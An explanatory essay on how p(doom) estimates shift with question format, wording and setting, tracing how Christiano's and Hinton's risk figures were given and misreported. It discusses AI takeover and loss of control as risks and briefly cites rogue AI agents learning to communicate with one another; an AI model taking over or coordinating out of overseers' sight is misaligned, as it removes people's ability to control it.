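Some people answer 50% to mean that they have no idea. Several surveys had asked people to estimate the chance of fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer, and had found a cluster of answers at 50. In two studies reported in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999) found that the cluster appeared when people could write in any number and vanished when they chose from a scale with the options marked. They concluded that an open question leads some people to use "fifty-fifty" as an expression of not knowing. In a follow-up paper, *What Number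 is “Fifty‐Fifty”?*, Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002) considered how analysts should handle the surplus 50s. Discarding all of them would be a mistake, because some people do mean a probability of 50%.

"What's your p(doom)?" is the kind of open question that produced the cluster. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of human extinction at about 50% in an interview. According to Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Irving did not specify a time horizon. He has worked on AI safety for years, and the studies above give no reason to think he had no idea what to answer. But a listener who hears only "50%" can't tell whether the speaker has weighed the arguments and found them balanced or has never tried to weigh them.

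It matters whether a 50% comes from ignorance, because such a figure depends on how the person divides up the possibilities. Someone who sees two outcomes, doom and no doom, and has no idea which is more likely will say 50%. If they instead see three outcomes, extinction, survival under AI control and survival under human control, they will give extinction a third, and doom two thirds if it includes AI control. An interviewer could find out whether a guest's 50% comes from ignorance by asking if they would be surprised to learn that the true figure was 5%.

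Offhand answers of "fifty-fifty" bias a collection of estimates towards the middle. The answer is too high for a guest who would have settled on 5% after some thought, and too low for one who would have settled on 90%.

### Saying it and writing it

People also express themselves differently in speech than in writing. *Expression Modalities* (Berger, Rocklage and Packard, 2021) reports six studies of how consumers describe things they have bought or tried, none of them about AI or probabilities. The first compared 110 YouTube video reviews with 110 written Amazon reviews of the same ten products, which included headphones and camera lenses. The researchers transcribed the videos and scored the language using a list of 1,541 words rated for emotionality. "Amazing" and "excellent" are rated equally positive, but "amazing" is rated more emotional.

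The written reviews were less emotional than the videos. People who make videos may differ from those who write reviews, so the later studies included more controlled tests. Berger and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to deliberation. Speakers usually plan a sentence while saying it and use whatever comes to mind first, which tends to be a feeling, while writers can stop and think. They say formality, permanence and audience size may also contribute.

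The studies measured how emotional people's language was, which is separate from how extreme their opinions were, so they don't show that people give higher p(doom) figures aloud than in writing. A frightened speaker and a calm writer could both believe the probability is 20%. The result is better evidence about the words around the number, such as whether a speaker calls the risk "terrifying" or "substantial", than about the number itself.

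A podcast conversation is spoken, but like published writing it is permanent and public, and a guest on a program about AI can usually expect to be asked for a probability and prepare an answer. That answer may take more thought than a written social media post.

In conversation, the people listening can also affect the number more directly. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, Bensinger's forum post about his survey of safety researchers, described two conversations with people who seemed likely to be put off by high numbers. The commenter noticed afterwards that they had unintentionally given uncharacteristically low probabilities for transformative AI within ten years. This is one person's recollection, and it concerns when AI will arrive, not whether it will be catastrophic. Presumably, someone speaking to worried people could give higher numbers than usual.

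### Percentages and "1 in X"

The most dramatic effect of format comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to forecast rare and distant events. In 2022 it ran a tournament in which superforecasters and experts estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100, and it also surveyed 912 college graduates. Everyone gave percentages. The medians were:

| Group | Extinction by 2100, any cause | Extinction by 2100, caused by AI |
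|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.38% |
| Experts | 6% | 3% |
| College graduates | 5% | 2% |

The institute then tried a different format with people from the college-graduate sample. It gave them examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". Their median for extinction from any cause fell from 5% (1 in 20) to 1 in 15 million.

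The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the fall. The lightning figure may have acted as an anchor, because 1 in 20 looks very large next to 1 in 300,000. The blank after "1 in" may also have led people to write large numbers, as a percentage box leads them to write whole numbers between 0 and 100.

The smaller answer isn't necessarily the better one. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from an asteroid or comet at about 1 in a million over a century. An estimate of 1 in 15 million for extinction from every cause, including nuclear war and engineered pandemics, is far lower than his figure for asteroids and comets alone. The graduates probably had no stable probability in mind, whichever format they were given.

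In a comment on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the post that introduced the tournament's results, an employee of the institute wrote that the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee thought it had probably affected the tournament's participants less, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. This is plausible, but the follow-up tested neither group.

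AI Impacts considered whether the effect undermines its own surveys of AI researchers, whose median answer to its extinction questions is usually 5%. Some of them may have meant a far smaller number and typed 5 because it felt small. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its survey methods argues that someone who believed the probability was 0.0001% and felt obliged to enter a whole number would choose 0 or 1. It adds that many respondents entered 10% or 50%, which are hard to explain as attempts at a tiny number.

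The graduates' median moved from 5% to almost nothing, which seems odd but still weakens the first reply. The same document contains a better argument. If 5% were only an artifact of the format, people who thought harder and came across other examples of rare events should often cut their estimates drastically. But the respondents who had thought most about smarter-than-human machines gave estimates similar to or slightly higher than the others'.

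### How AI Impacts words the question

Differences in wording have smaller effects, but they apply directly to AI researchers. AI Impacts randomly assigns its respondents to different versions of the extinction question, so differences between the groups' answers should come from the wording and chance. In 2023 it had 2,778 respondents. The medians were:

| What the question asks about | 2022 | 2023 |
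|---|---|---|
| Advances in AI causing extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, with no date | 5% | 5% |
| Humans' inability to control advanced AI causing the same outcome, with no date | 10% | 10% |
| Advances in AI causing the same outcome within 100 years | – | 5% |
| The long-run effect of advanced AI being extremely bad, for example human extinction | 5% | 5% |

In the second row, the median estimate for a catastrophe caused by people's inability to control AI was twice the median for a catastrophe caused by advances in AI generally, in both years. The first event can't be more likely than the second, because it is one form of it. No individual contradicted themselves, because different people answered the two versions. One possible explanation is that the narrower question describes how the disaster would happen, which makes it easier to imagine. Psychologists have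 found in other fields that people often judge a detailed story more likely than the general category it belongs to.

The doubling is also less impressive than it looks, because people round their answers. When most people answer 0, 1, 5, 10 or 20, the median will usually be one of those numbers. If 49% of respondents say 10% or more, the median may be 5%, and if two more people in every hundred move up to 10%, the median becomes 10%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

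Adding a 100-year limit to the question had little effect. The median stayed at 5%, and the mean fell from 16.2% to 14.4%. Perhaps most respondents thought that if AI destroys humanity, it will do so within a century. Or perhaps they paid little attention to the limit, in which case an offhand answer about this decade may not differ much from one about the next 100 years.

AI Impacts surveyed 1,580 researchers in December 2024 for its next survey, published in 2026. Globaia's *How It Could Go*, a set of visualizations of possible AI futures, gives the median as 10% on a question with no date, and describes this as double the 2023 figure. For the reason above, a change from 5% to 10% may mean that only a modest share of researchers became more worried. The comparison also requires the same question wording, since the question about control already had a median of 10% in 2023.

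The missing date also prevents some comparisons. Globaia converts the tournament forecasts into yearly rates of about 1 in 20,000 for the superforecasters' 0.38% by 2100 and about 1 in 2,500 for the experts' 3%. It can't convert the researchers' 10% because that estimate has no end date.

Larger changes to the question can produce much larger differences. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a survey at Harvard University that adapted the undated question. Before the event, the audience's median answer fell in the 40% to 60% band, and the mean was 50.5%. The organizers had added the word "unimpeded", which may have led people to imagine that nobody would intervene, and had asked them to choose a band instead of writing in a number. The audience had also chosen to attend an event about AI risk, and answered more than two years after the researchers.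 The paper lists all four differences as likely reasons for the gap between the audience's answers and the researchers', but the data don't show how much each one contributed.

Even people who work on AI safety give different answers to related questions. In a survey, Bensinger asked some of them how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been. The median answer was 20% when the stated cause was too little technical safety research, and 30% when it was AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended. These answers are consistent, since more research might not prevent every failure of that kind.

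Estimates of when powerful AI will arrive are even more sensitive to how it is described. In 2023 the median researcher gave a 50% chance that high-level machine intelligence would exist by 2047. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that when AI Impacts asked about the full automation of labor, the median date was more than 69 years later. Someone who starts a p(doom) estimate for 2100 by estimating when powerful AI will exist could therefore get very different results depending on which description they have in mind.

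Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the survey because he thought many of its questions assumed the perspective of people worried about extinction, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. AI Impacts points out that its invitation does not mention risk, and that half of respondents answer a question about everyday harms such as misinformation before they see any mention of extinction. But agreement between the survey's versions of the question can't fully answer his objection, because every version is about an extreme catastrophe.

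### One guest, several honest answers

Suppose a podcast host says to a guest, "In 2023 you told someone 20%. What's your p(doom) now?" To give a meaningful answer, the guest has to settle several things in a few seconds:

- the event, including whether it covers a war or pandemic that AI only helped to cause;
- the date by which it has to happen;
- the conditions, such as whether anyone builds superintelligence and whether governments restrict it;
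- whether to give an independent impression or an all-things-considered estimate, the choice behind Hinton's two numbers.

Even specialists with time to think disagree about the first item. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey of experts and superforecasters that closed in June 2026. Some respondents thought AI was entangled with nearly every source of catastrophe. Others treated the main non-AI dangers as separate and attributed a smaller share of the total risk to AI.

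Suppose the guest thinks superintelligence has a 40% chance of arriving within ten years and a 90% chance of arriving by 2100. Whenever it arrives, the guest sees a 50% chance that strong international controls will be in place. The guest puts the chance of AI takeover at 10% with controls and 50% without them, or 30% on average. Any takeover would come soon after superintelligence arrives and would have a 50% chance of killing everyone. The guest's colleagues put the chance of takeover by 2100 at 10%, and the guest gives equal weight to the colleagues' estimate and the guest's own when combining them.

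| What the guest takes "doom" to mean | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction within ten years | 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.50 | 6% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.90 × 0.30 × 0.50 | 13.5% |
| Takeover by 2100, after allowing for colleagues' views | (27% + 10%) ÷ 2 | 18.5% |
| Takeover by 2100, from the guest's own reasoning | 0.90 × 0.30 | 27% |
| Takeover if someone builds superintelligence | (10% + 50%) ÷ 2 | 30% |
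| Takeover if someone builds it without strong controls | Stated directly | 50% |

All six answers are honest, and the highest is more than eight times the lowest. The host's question may also influence which one the guest chooses. If the guest already has 20% in mind, it would be natural to round 18.5% and say "still about 20%". In that case the anchor would have changed which question the guest answered, but not what they believed. If the guest's 2023 figure was for extinction, though, "still about 20%" would hide a fall in their estimate from 20% to 13.5%.

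Some public answers specify more than others. Klainerman contrasts Irving's 50%, which has no time frame, with the answer of Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly gave a 70% risk of extinction within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Williams's number is higher, but the condition may explain part of the difference. If he thought regulation fairly likely and effective, his unconditional estimate could be lower than Irving's. A similar problem arose with Paul Christiano's answer on a 2023 podcast, which spread more widely than his explanation of what it covered.

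A guest who has thought about AI risk for years may have decided long before the interview which event, date and conditions their estimate covers. They can then answer in two seconds by remembering the result. Bengio's 20%, for instance, was casually phrased but based on a calculation. The studies of anchoring and of fifty-fifty answers mostly asked people about things they had little reason to have worked out beforehand, so the findings are a poor guide to how much a specialist's answer would move.

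In the AI Impacts survey, respondents who had given little or very little thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or similar disempowerment, the same as the whole group. If a lack of prior thought pushed answers strongly in one direction, we would expect the two medians to differ. This is weak evidence, however, because people who worry about AI are more likely to spend time thinking about it, which could hide an effect of the thinking itself.

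## What happened to the numbers Paul Christiano gave on a podcast?

The guest in that example is fictional, but Paul Christiano had a similar experience in April 2023. He had led the language model alignment team at OpenAI and was running the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He gave two probabilities on a podcast and explained them in writing within days, but news outlets then reported the podcast figures without the explanation.

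The podcast was Bankless, which mostly covers cryptocurrency. Subscribers got early access to the episode on April 22, the date on its page, Bankless' *How to Solve AI Alignment with Paul Christiano* (2023). Everyone else could listen from Monday, April 24, the date in a podcast app's listing, Metacast's *How to Solve AI Alignment with Paul Christiano* (2023). The episode lasts nearly two hours, and according to its timestamps, the section "Percentage Likelihood of Death by AI" takes about two minutes.

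The hosts asked Christiano how likely a "full-out Eliezer Yudkowsky doom scenario" was. According to Business Insider's *Ex-OpenAI researcher says there's a 50% chance AI development could end in 'doom'* (2023), he saw perhaps "a 10-20% chance of AI takeover, [with] many [or] most humans dead". He expected much faster change about a year after AI systems became "a pretty big deal". Many later troubles might therefore "feel like AI problems", since they would come so soon after people built AI. Overall, this brought him "more up to a 50/50 chance of doom" shortly after AI reaches human level.

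He had answered one question with probabilities for two different events. The words "more up to" suggest that the second includes the first, and the remark about later troubles explains most of the difference. But he didn't define "doom", and listeners had to work out the rest while the conversation went on. The hosts passed on only the lower figure. In *Why you need to listen to our conversation with Paul Christiano*, a preview for subscribers, Hoffman described it as a 10–20% chance that misaligned AI leads to a catastrophe for the human race.

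Christiano probably had the lower figure in mind before the podcast. In an earlier written comment about Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting disaster, he put the risk of losing control to AI closer to 20% than to 99.99%, and called extinction a bit less likely.

### The written breakdown

On April 27, three days after the public release, Christiano published a short post on his views on "doom". He said in the comments that he wrote it largely because he had seen some people misinterpret a few numbers he quoted on a podcast. In the post, he distinguishes dying from having a bad future, and being killed by AI from being killed soon afterwards by something else. He gives three main estimates, in which "powerful AI" means AI that can make human labor obsolete.

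| Event | Probability | How it adds up |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% for AI that humans build, plus 7% for smarter AI that those systems build later |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover, plus 9% for other reasons, such as a more destructive war |
| Humanity has irreversibly damaged its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% for takeover, plus 9% for mass death without takeover, plus 15% for anything else, such as a permanent dystopia |

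The three totals overlap, so they shouldn't be added together. The 11% for takeovers that kill most people counts towards all three. The 46% consists of 11% for a takeover in which most people die, 11% for a takeover in which most people live, 9% for mass death without a takeover, and 15% for other irreversible damage to humanity's future. The remaining 54% is the probability that humanity doesn't irreversibly damage its future in that time.

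The even split between deadly and survivable takeovers is only approximate. A reader pointed out that the 11% covers deaths within ten years, while the 22% covers takeovers at any time, so some takeovers that look survivable might kill most people later. Christiano had told another reader that almost all of his takeover probability fell within the ten years, and that his views weren't precise enough to separate the two. He said that "most humans" meant more than half. He also conceded that he had been imprecise in calling the 9% an "extinction" probability when he added up the 46%.

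Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of the steps in a single scenario, whereas Christiano added the probabilities of separate outcomes. Adding can make an estimate too high, the opposite of the multiple-stage fallacy, because every further way for things to go wrong raises the total. Christiano's 15% for everything else is the most vulnerable to this error. He supports it with only a few examples, including "driving ourselves crazy", and one commenter was surprised that he thought such outcomes roughly as likely as takeover.

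The post is only partly a considered estimate by the four tests in the first section. It defines its events fairly well, and Christiano had time to revise it. But he gives little reasoning for any particular number, and he called them all "just best guesses". The post's main addition to the podcast answer is a clear statement of what each number refers to.

### Which spoken number matches which written one?

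The spoken "50/50" corresponds to the 46%, though not exactly, since "shortly after" became ten years and AI at "human level" became AI that makes human labor obsolete. The meaning of "doom" matters most. Most people die in fewer than half of the bad futures included in the 46% (20 percentage points), and about a third of those futures (15 points) involve neither mass death nor takeover.

The spoken 10–20% is harder to place, but it probably best matches the 15% for takeover by AI that humans build. In a later comment, Christiano again used 10–20% for the chance that humans irreversibly lose control of AI systems, without mentioning deaths. The spoken figure could also correspond to the 22% for any takeover, or to the 11% for takeovers that kill most people, which is closest to the published wording. But journalists added the word "with" to that wording in square brackets. Without it, Christiano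 may have been naming takeover and then describing what it might be like.

None of the quoted podcast figures corresponds to the 20% probability of most humans dying within ten years, although many people would take "doom" to mean that outcome.

Even readers who knew Christiano's work had been confused. One commenter, who put the chance of an irreversibly damaged future at 80–90%, had thought Christiano's figure was closer to 20% than to 50%. The commenter had apparently mistaken his estimate for AI takeover for his overall estimate of an irreversibly damaged future. Some newspapers were about to make the reverse mistake.

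Christiano gave another 50% figure in the discussion, as his rough guess at the probability that AI systems built by humans would take over if nobody made any effort to prevent it. His figure for the world as he expected it to be was 15%. If nobody ever made any effort, he thought the eventual risk might be 80–90%, though he doubted that the condition was fully coherent. He described the figures in the post as "all-things-considered", meaning that they allow for people doing their best to prevent disaster. Aird uses the term differently, for estimates that give weight to other people's opinions.

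### How precise did he think the numbers were?

Christiano wrote that he gives different numbers on different days. He might say 50% one day, 66% the next, and 33% the day after. Sometimes he has considered new evidence, but normally the variation is just noise. A reader suggested that he report his average over many days, or his usual range, instead of his estimate at the time of writing.

He also told readers to treat the percentages as having "0.5 significant figures", which can be taken fairly literally. One significant figure allows roughly ten different values between a number and ten times that number. Half a figure allows about three, each roughly double the one before, for instance 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%. On this scale, 46% and "50/50" are the same estimate, as are 20% and 22%, but 11% and 46% are still clearly different. Mistaking which event one of his numbers refers to can therefore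 introduce a larger error than the day-to-day variation in his own estimates.

Christiano didn't recommend deferring to any of his numbers, even the 15% for takeover by AI that humans build, which was the only one that had much to do with his job. He "definitely wouldn't recommend" deferring to the others, which he had only thought about a bit in passing. Those included the 46%, the written version of the figure that soon made headlines.

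Another commenter made their own rough estimates and got 24% for takeover, close to Christiano's 22%. The commenter guessed that the numbers were similar mostly because explicit probabilities are so uninformative on this subject. Christiano largely agreed. He thought his numbers added little to his basic view that takeover is a real possibility, that a lot will happen in the ten years after powerful AI, and that the world is fairly robust against extinction but not against other failures.

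### The headlines of May 2023

The Independent published its article on May 3, six days after the post. Cuthbertson (2023), in *ChatGPT creator says there’s 50% chance AI ends in ‘doom’*, wrote that Christiano saw a significant chance of AI destroying humanity. The only figure in the article is the "50/50 chance of doom". Christiano had put the chance that most humans die at 20%, so a reader who believed the article would have had a number at least two and a half times too high. The article quotes his remark about troubles that may "feel like AI problems", but without the 10–20% figure, readers couldn't tell that he was explaining the difference between two estimates.

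The description "ChatGPT creator" also exaggerated Christiano's role. He had helped invent the method of training on human feedback that ChatGPT relies on, but he left OpenAI in 2021, and ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

Business Insider also put 50% in its headline, but it reported both figures, in the clearest order. It had asked Christiano for comment outside normal working hours and had not yet heard back. TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?* relied on that article and also put 50% in its headline, but said in the text that Christiano saw only a relatively small chance of most people being wiped out. That is closer to his written view than The Independent's version.

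Other journalists put the lower number in their headlines. Bove (2023), in *OpenAI’s former top safety researcher says there’s a ‘10 to 20% chance’*, published in Fortune on May 3, quoted both figures but put the 50-50 first. That order leaves "more up to" with nothing to refer back to and makes the two numbers look contradictory. At Futurism, Al-Sibai's *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There’s a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse* used only the top of the 10–20% range in its headline. The article also tied the 50-50 to AI passing "the human sentience threshold", but Christiano had been talking about what AI systems can do, not whether they are conscious.

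None of these five articles mentions the written breakdown, though Bove quoted from a question-and-answer session that Christiano had once held on LessWrong, the forum where he had just posted his numbers. We can't tell whether the reporters missed the post or saw it and left it out. Two of the five headlines used the lower figure or the top of its range, so they didn't always choose the most alarming number.

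The 50% also spread on social media. After the post appeared, someone cited a tweet that gave Christiano's current p(doom) as 50% and asked whether he had changed his mind. He replied that the tweet probably referred to the chance of an irreversibly damaged future, and that presenting it as the probability of AI killing everyone was "not really right". He was still guessing 10–20% for loss of control, but said he should probably think harder about that number at some point and had no idea which way it would move. He also didn't know what people generally meant by p(doom). He suspected they assumed that nearly all the danger comes from losing control of AI and that losing control always means extinction, and he found both assumptions hard to defend.

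In December 2026, Wikipedia's table of p(doom) values still gave a single figure for Christiano, 50%, dated May 3, 2023. That is the date of the Independent article the entry cites, so the number looks newer than the post that explains it. An explanatory note links to Christiano's post and gives the correct event for the 50%. It also lists about 20% each for takeover and human extinction, although Christiano gave the second figure for the death of most humans, not all.

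The case shows that a bare number can keep circulating for years after a clear, public explanation is available. We can't tell from it how often this happens. People remember this case because the number was misunderstood, whereas a podcast figure that reporters understood correctly would have left much less of a record. The case also doesn't show that the written numbers were more accurate than the spoken ones, since nobody yet knows how any of these events will turn out.

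### The numbers he gave in 2026

Christiano published new estimates on September 9, 2026, when he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) warned of a meaningful risk that rapid AI progress leads to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. In a footnote, he put this risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years. He again cautioned that he had no model that could produce precise or stable estimates.

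The two figures imply that he expected the danger to grow. A constant 4% a year would give 1 − 0.96³, or about 11.5%, over three years. To reach 15%, the risk in the second and third years would have to average about 6% a year. These figures are hard to compare with his 2023 estimates, because the 22% for takeover had no calendar date. His total could have stayed the same even if he had come to expect the danger sooner.

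This time the statement that journalists were quoting included the numbers. Axios quoted it the same day in an article that listed several other people's percentages, but left out the 4% and the 15%.

Two months later Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that he opened by claiming a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He found it hard to say how high, but put it at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. Unlike the earlier 50% figures, this one has a deadline and depends on the pace of development. It is consistent with the 15% from September, which allowed for people slowing down.

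According to the subtitle of Wells's article, a top AI researcher says AI will probably kill most of us. Christiano doesn't go that far in the passages Wells quotes. He thought it "reasonably likely" that many people would die during or soon after a takeover. He also said an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. But the most likely cause can still be fairly unlikely. If a person has a 30% chance of dying from AI and no more than a 20% chance of dying from any other single cause, AI is the most likely cause, but the person will still probably die of something else.

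A week after the first lecture, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Christiano to estimate the risk of takeover in the next 6 to 12 months. Christiano answered that it is "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year" (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He said it would be significantly more than 10% if developers moved at full speed, without precautions that slowed them much. He also saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year on the current path. These estimates roughly fit his September statement, in which he expected humanity to lose control of any superintelligence built without more robust alignment. If "expect" means a probability of at least a half, multiplying that by the one-in-three chance gives about 17% or more.

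The Next Web covered the interview the next day under the headline *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). The headline identifies Christiano by his board seat, but the article makes clear that he was speaking as a private citizen. It also quotes his answer in full, which shows that he was choosing between two orders of magnitude, 1% and 10%. His September figure of 4% is four times 1%, while 10% is only 2.5 times 4%, so someone who still believed 4% could honestly call the risk more like 10% than 1%.

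Christiano's estimate may also have risen. Constantin reports that Christiano pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had produced in about a month. A move from 4% to 10% would mean he more than doubled his estimate in ten weeks, but he may have only been naming the nearest order of magnitude without changing his estimate at all. Patel could have asked whether he still believed the 4%, though the question might have anchored his answer.

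## Do speakers stand by their numbers, and how much do the numbers move?

Christiano's apparent move from 4% to 10% in the autumn of 2026 may be an update on new evidence, an answer to a different question (he was only choosing between 1% and 10% as orders of magnitude), or noise. The same explanations apply whenever a person's probability changes, and only an update gives other people a reason to reconsider their own views. Answers to different questions are not comparable, and if the change was noise, an average of several answers is a better guide than the latest one.

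A large change is less likely to be noise, but percentage points are a poor measure of size, because going from 1% to 6% is a much bigger change than going from 50% to 55%. Odds, the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, are a better measure. A move from 10% to 20% raises the odds from 1/9 to 1/4, a factor of 2.25.

Christiano and Carlsmith, who both appear in earlier sections, described how much their answers varied. Christiano said he might answer 33% one day and 66% another, which is about a fourfold change in odds. Carlsmith's central estimate ranged from roughly 1% to 10%, an 11-fold change in odds. Their answers varied this much even after years of thinking about the subject, so a less than fourfold change in odds could easily be noise. But someone who has memorized a number will repeat it with hardly any variation, however little they have thought about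 it since.

### Geoffrey Hinton's answers

Hinton recalled in Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Geoffrey Hinton (remote) and Nicholas Thompson (in-person)* that he became acutely aware of the existential threat at the beginning of 2023. That March, a CBS interviewer asked him to estimate the chance of AI wiping out humanity. According to the transcript in *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote*, he laughed, said it was somewhere between 0 and 100 percent, and added only that it was "not inconceivable". His first specific estimate seems to have been about 10%, later that year. The table shows how his answers changed.

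| Date | Setting | Number | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | CBS | None | AI wiping out humanity |
| 2023 | Unclear | About 10% | AI catastrophe |
| 2024 | Session at METR, a group that evaluates AI models | Over 50% (own view), 10–20% (allowing for others' views) | The existential threat |
| 2024 | BBC | About 50% | AI trying to take over in 5 to 20 years |
| June 2024 | BNN Bloomberg | 50-50 | AI outsmarting humanity |
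| December 2024 | BBC Radio 4 | 10–20% | Human extinction within three decades |
| April 2025 | CBS | 10–20% | AI taking control from humans |
| July 2025 | Public interview with Nicholas Thompson | 20% | AI killing everyone within 20 years |
| August 2026 | CNN | 10–20% | p(doom) |
| September 2026 | BBC *Newsnight* | 10% | Human extinction within a decade |

Hinton's three figures of 50% or more answer three different questions, so the numbers alone don't show that he was very worried in the middle of 2024 and calmer by the end of the year. The figure in BNN Bloomberg's *50 50 chance that AI outsmarts humanity Geoffrey Hinton says* (2024) concerns what AI will be able to do. The BBC figure, which a Japanese blogger discusses in *Geoffrey Hinton : 大多数の AI 専門家は AI が人間の知性を超えると予想している* (2024), concerns an attempt to take over, which could fail. Only the figure from METR is a p(doom), and he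 replaced it with a lower one in the same answer.

The three figures are also slightly hard to reconcile. AI could hardly destroy humanity against its will without outsmarting it, so if all three covered the same period, his probability of doom could not exceed his probability of humanity being outsmarted. The METR figure had no time limit, so both could be right.

#### A blended number is slow to move

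Hinton gave 10–20% at METR as an all-things-considered estimate, and such an estimate can hide a large change in the speaker's own view.

Suppose that his own probability was 50%, that the people he had in mind averaged 5% (the median answer of AI researchers in 2023), and that he ended up at 15%. He would then be giving his own view a weight of about 22%, because

0.22 × 50% + 0.78 × 5% ≈ 15%.

If his own probability later rose to 70% while everyone else's stayed at 5%, the blend would rise only to about 19%, and he could still honestly say "10 to 20%". We don't know the real weights, or whether he recalculated before his later interviews. He repeated the range in December 2024, April 2025 and August 2026, but that is poor evidence that his own view didn't change.

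#### Up, or not really?

The December 2024 interview got attention because Hinton's estimate seemed to have risen. Common Dreams' *'Godfather of AI' Demands Strict Regulations* reported that he believed the chances were growing, and set the new 10–20% beside his earlier 10% without saying when or where he had given the earlier figure. He was less definite on air. Asked whether he had changed his mind about a one-in-ten chance, he answered, "Not really, 10% to 20%." When the program's guest editor remarked that he was going up, he said, "If anything."

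Moving from 10% to 15%, the middle of the new range, multiplies the odds by about 1.6, which is well within the noise Christiano described. The new estimate was also for a more specific event, extinction within thirty years. Hinton said in the same interview that AI was developing "much faster" than he had expected, which could be a reason for more worry. But he said "not really" when asked if he had changed his mind, so we can't tell whether he made a small update or none.

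#### The interviewer's number

Hinton often responds to a number that someone else has supplied. In July 2025 Thompson asked him to confirm that he saw about a 20% risk of a catastrophe for humanity within two decades. Hinton replied, "More or less, yes," then described all such numbers as gut feelings, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025). Thompson jokingly asked whether he meant a 20% chance that AI would devour everyone or a certainty that it would devour 20% of the audience. Hinton confirmed the first, which is why the event in this row of the table is so clear.

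Fourteen months later, *Newsnight* asked Hinton about Hubinger's claim that AI had a greater than 10% chance of killing all humans within a decade. The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton’s AI warning* (2026) quotes him as calling 10% "not an unreasonable estimate", though he added that nobody really knew how to give a sensible one. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) rightly presented this as support for Hubinger. But agreeing that someone else's figure is reasonable is a weaker commitment than volunteering it, since Hinton might also have found 15% reasonable if *Newsnight* had asked about that.

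He accepted the interviewer's figure both times, once at 20% and once at 10%. Anchoring would produce this pattern, but we would also expect it from someone who has a wide range in mind and sees no point in arguing about where in that range the truth lies.

#### What did change

His estimate fell from 20% to 10% between July 2025 and September 2026, but the period it covered also halved, so the risk per decade may not have fallen. The table below converts his answers to a risk per decade, assuming a constant rate.

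| Answer | Implied risk per decade |
|---|---|
| 10–20% in 30 years (December 2024) | 3.5–7.2% |
| 20% in 20 years (July 2025) | 10.6% |
| 10% in 10 years (September 2026) | 10% |

On this scale the last two answers are almost the same, and both are higher than the first. A constant rate is a poor model of AI risk, for the reasons given in the first section, but Hinton's own account also suggests an increase. He said in the *Newsnight* interview that he used to think the danger was 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now thinks it is perhaps 10 or less, according to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近* (2026), a Chinese article based on Business Insider's coverage.

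This is the clearest update in his record, but it doesn't appear in the headline number. Suppose he has always thought that smarter-than-human AI carries a 15% risk of extinction, whenever it arrives. When he expected it in 30 to 50 years, he would have put the risk for the coming decade close to zero. If he now gives it a two-thirds chance of arriving within the decade, he would put that risk at 10%. His p(doom) with no time limit would have stayed at 15%.

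A shorter wait leaves less time to find out how to control such systems, so most people who shorten their timelines would also raise their total. Hinton could have good reasons not to, for example if he thinks governments will act sooner when the danger is obvious. He didn't explain on *Newsnight* why the window had shrunk so much, but in a later interview he did mention one development. Only a few years earlier, he said, the idea of rogue AI agents learning to communicate with one another had seemed like science fiction, "and it's all happened".

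### Hinton and Huang on whether the number means anything

In that later interview, Hinton was replying to Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia. In September 2026, Huang said on Ezra Klein's New York Times podcast that the 10–20% figure was "not grounded on science". He said that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong and that there had been enough of them. Huang also calls predictions of AI doom "hurtful" in *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026).

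The Guardian published Hinton's answer on October 13. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he said he wasn't predicting anything specific, only pointing to a serious risk. He said that if you heard a bus had a 10% chance of crashing, you wouldn't get on.

Hinton and Huang hardly disagree on the question of science. Hinton had called his number "just a wild guess" on CBS in April 2025, as quoted by TechSpot, and a gut feeling that July. In August 2026, a month before Huang's attack, he told CNN that "anybody who estimates probabilities like that is really just making a wild guess" (Scribner, 2026, *Here's how AI could kill us all*). His reply was also consistent with his earlier remarks in the University of Toronto's *The Godfather in Conversation*, where he said that nobody really knew what was going to happen and that he was just sounding the alarm.

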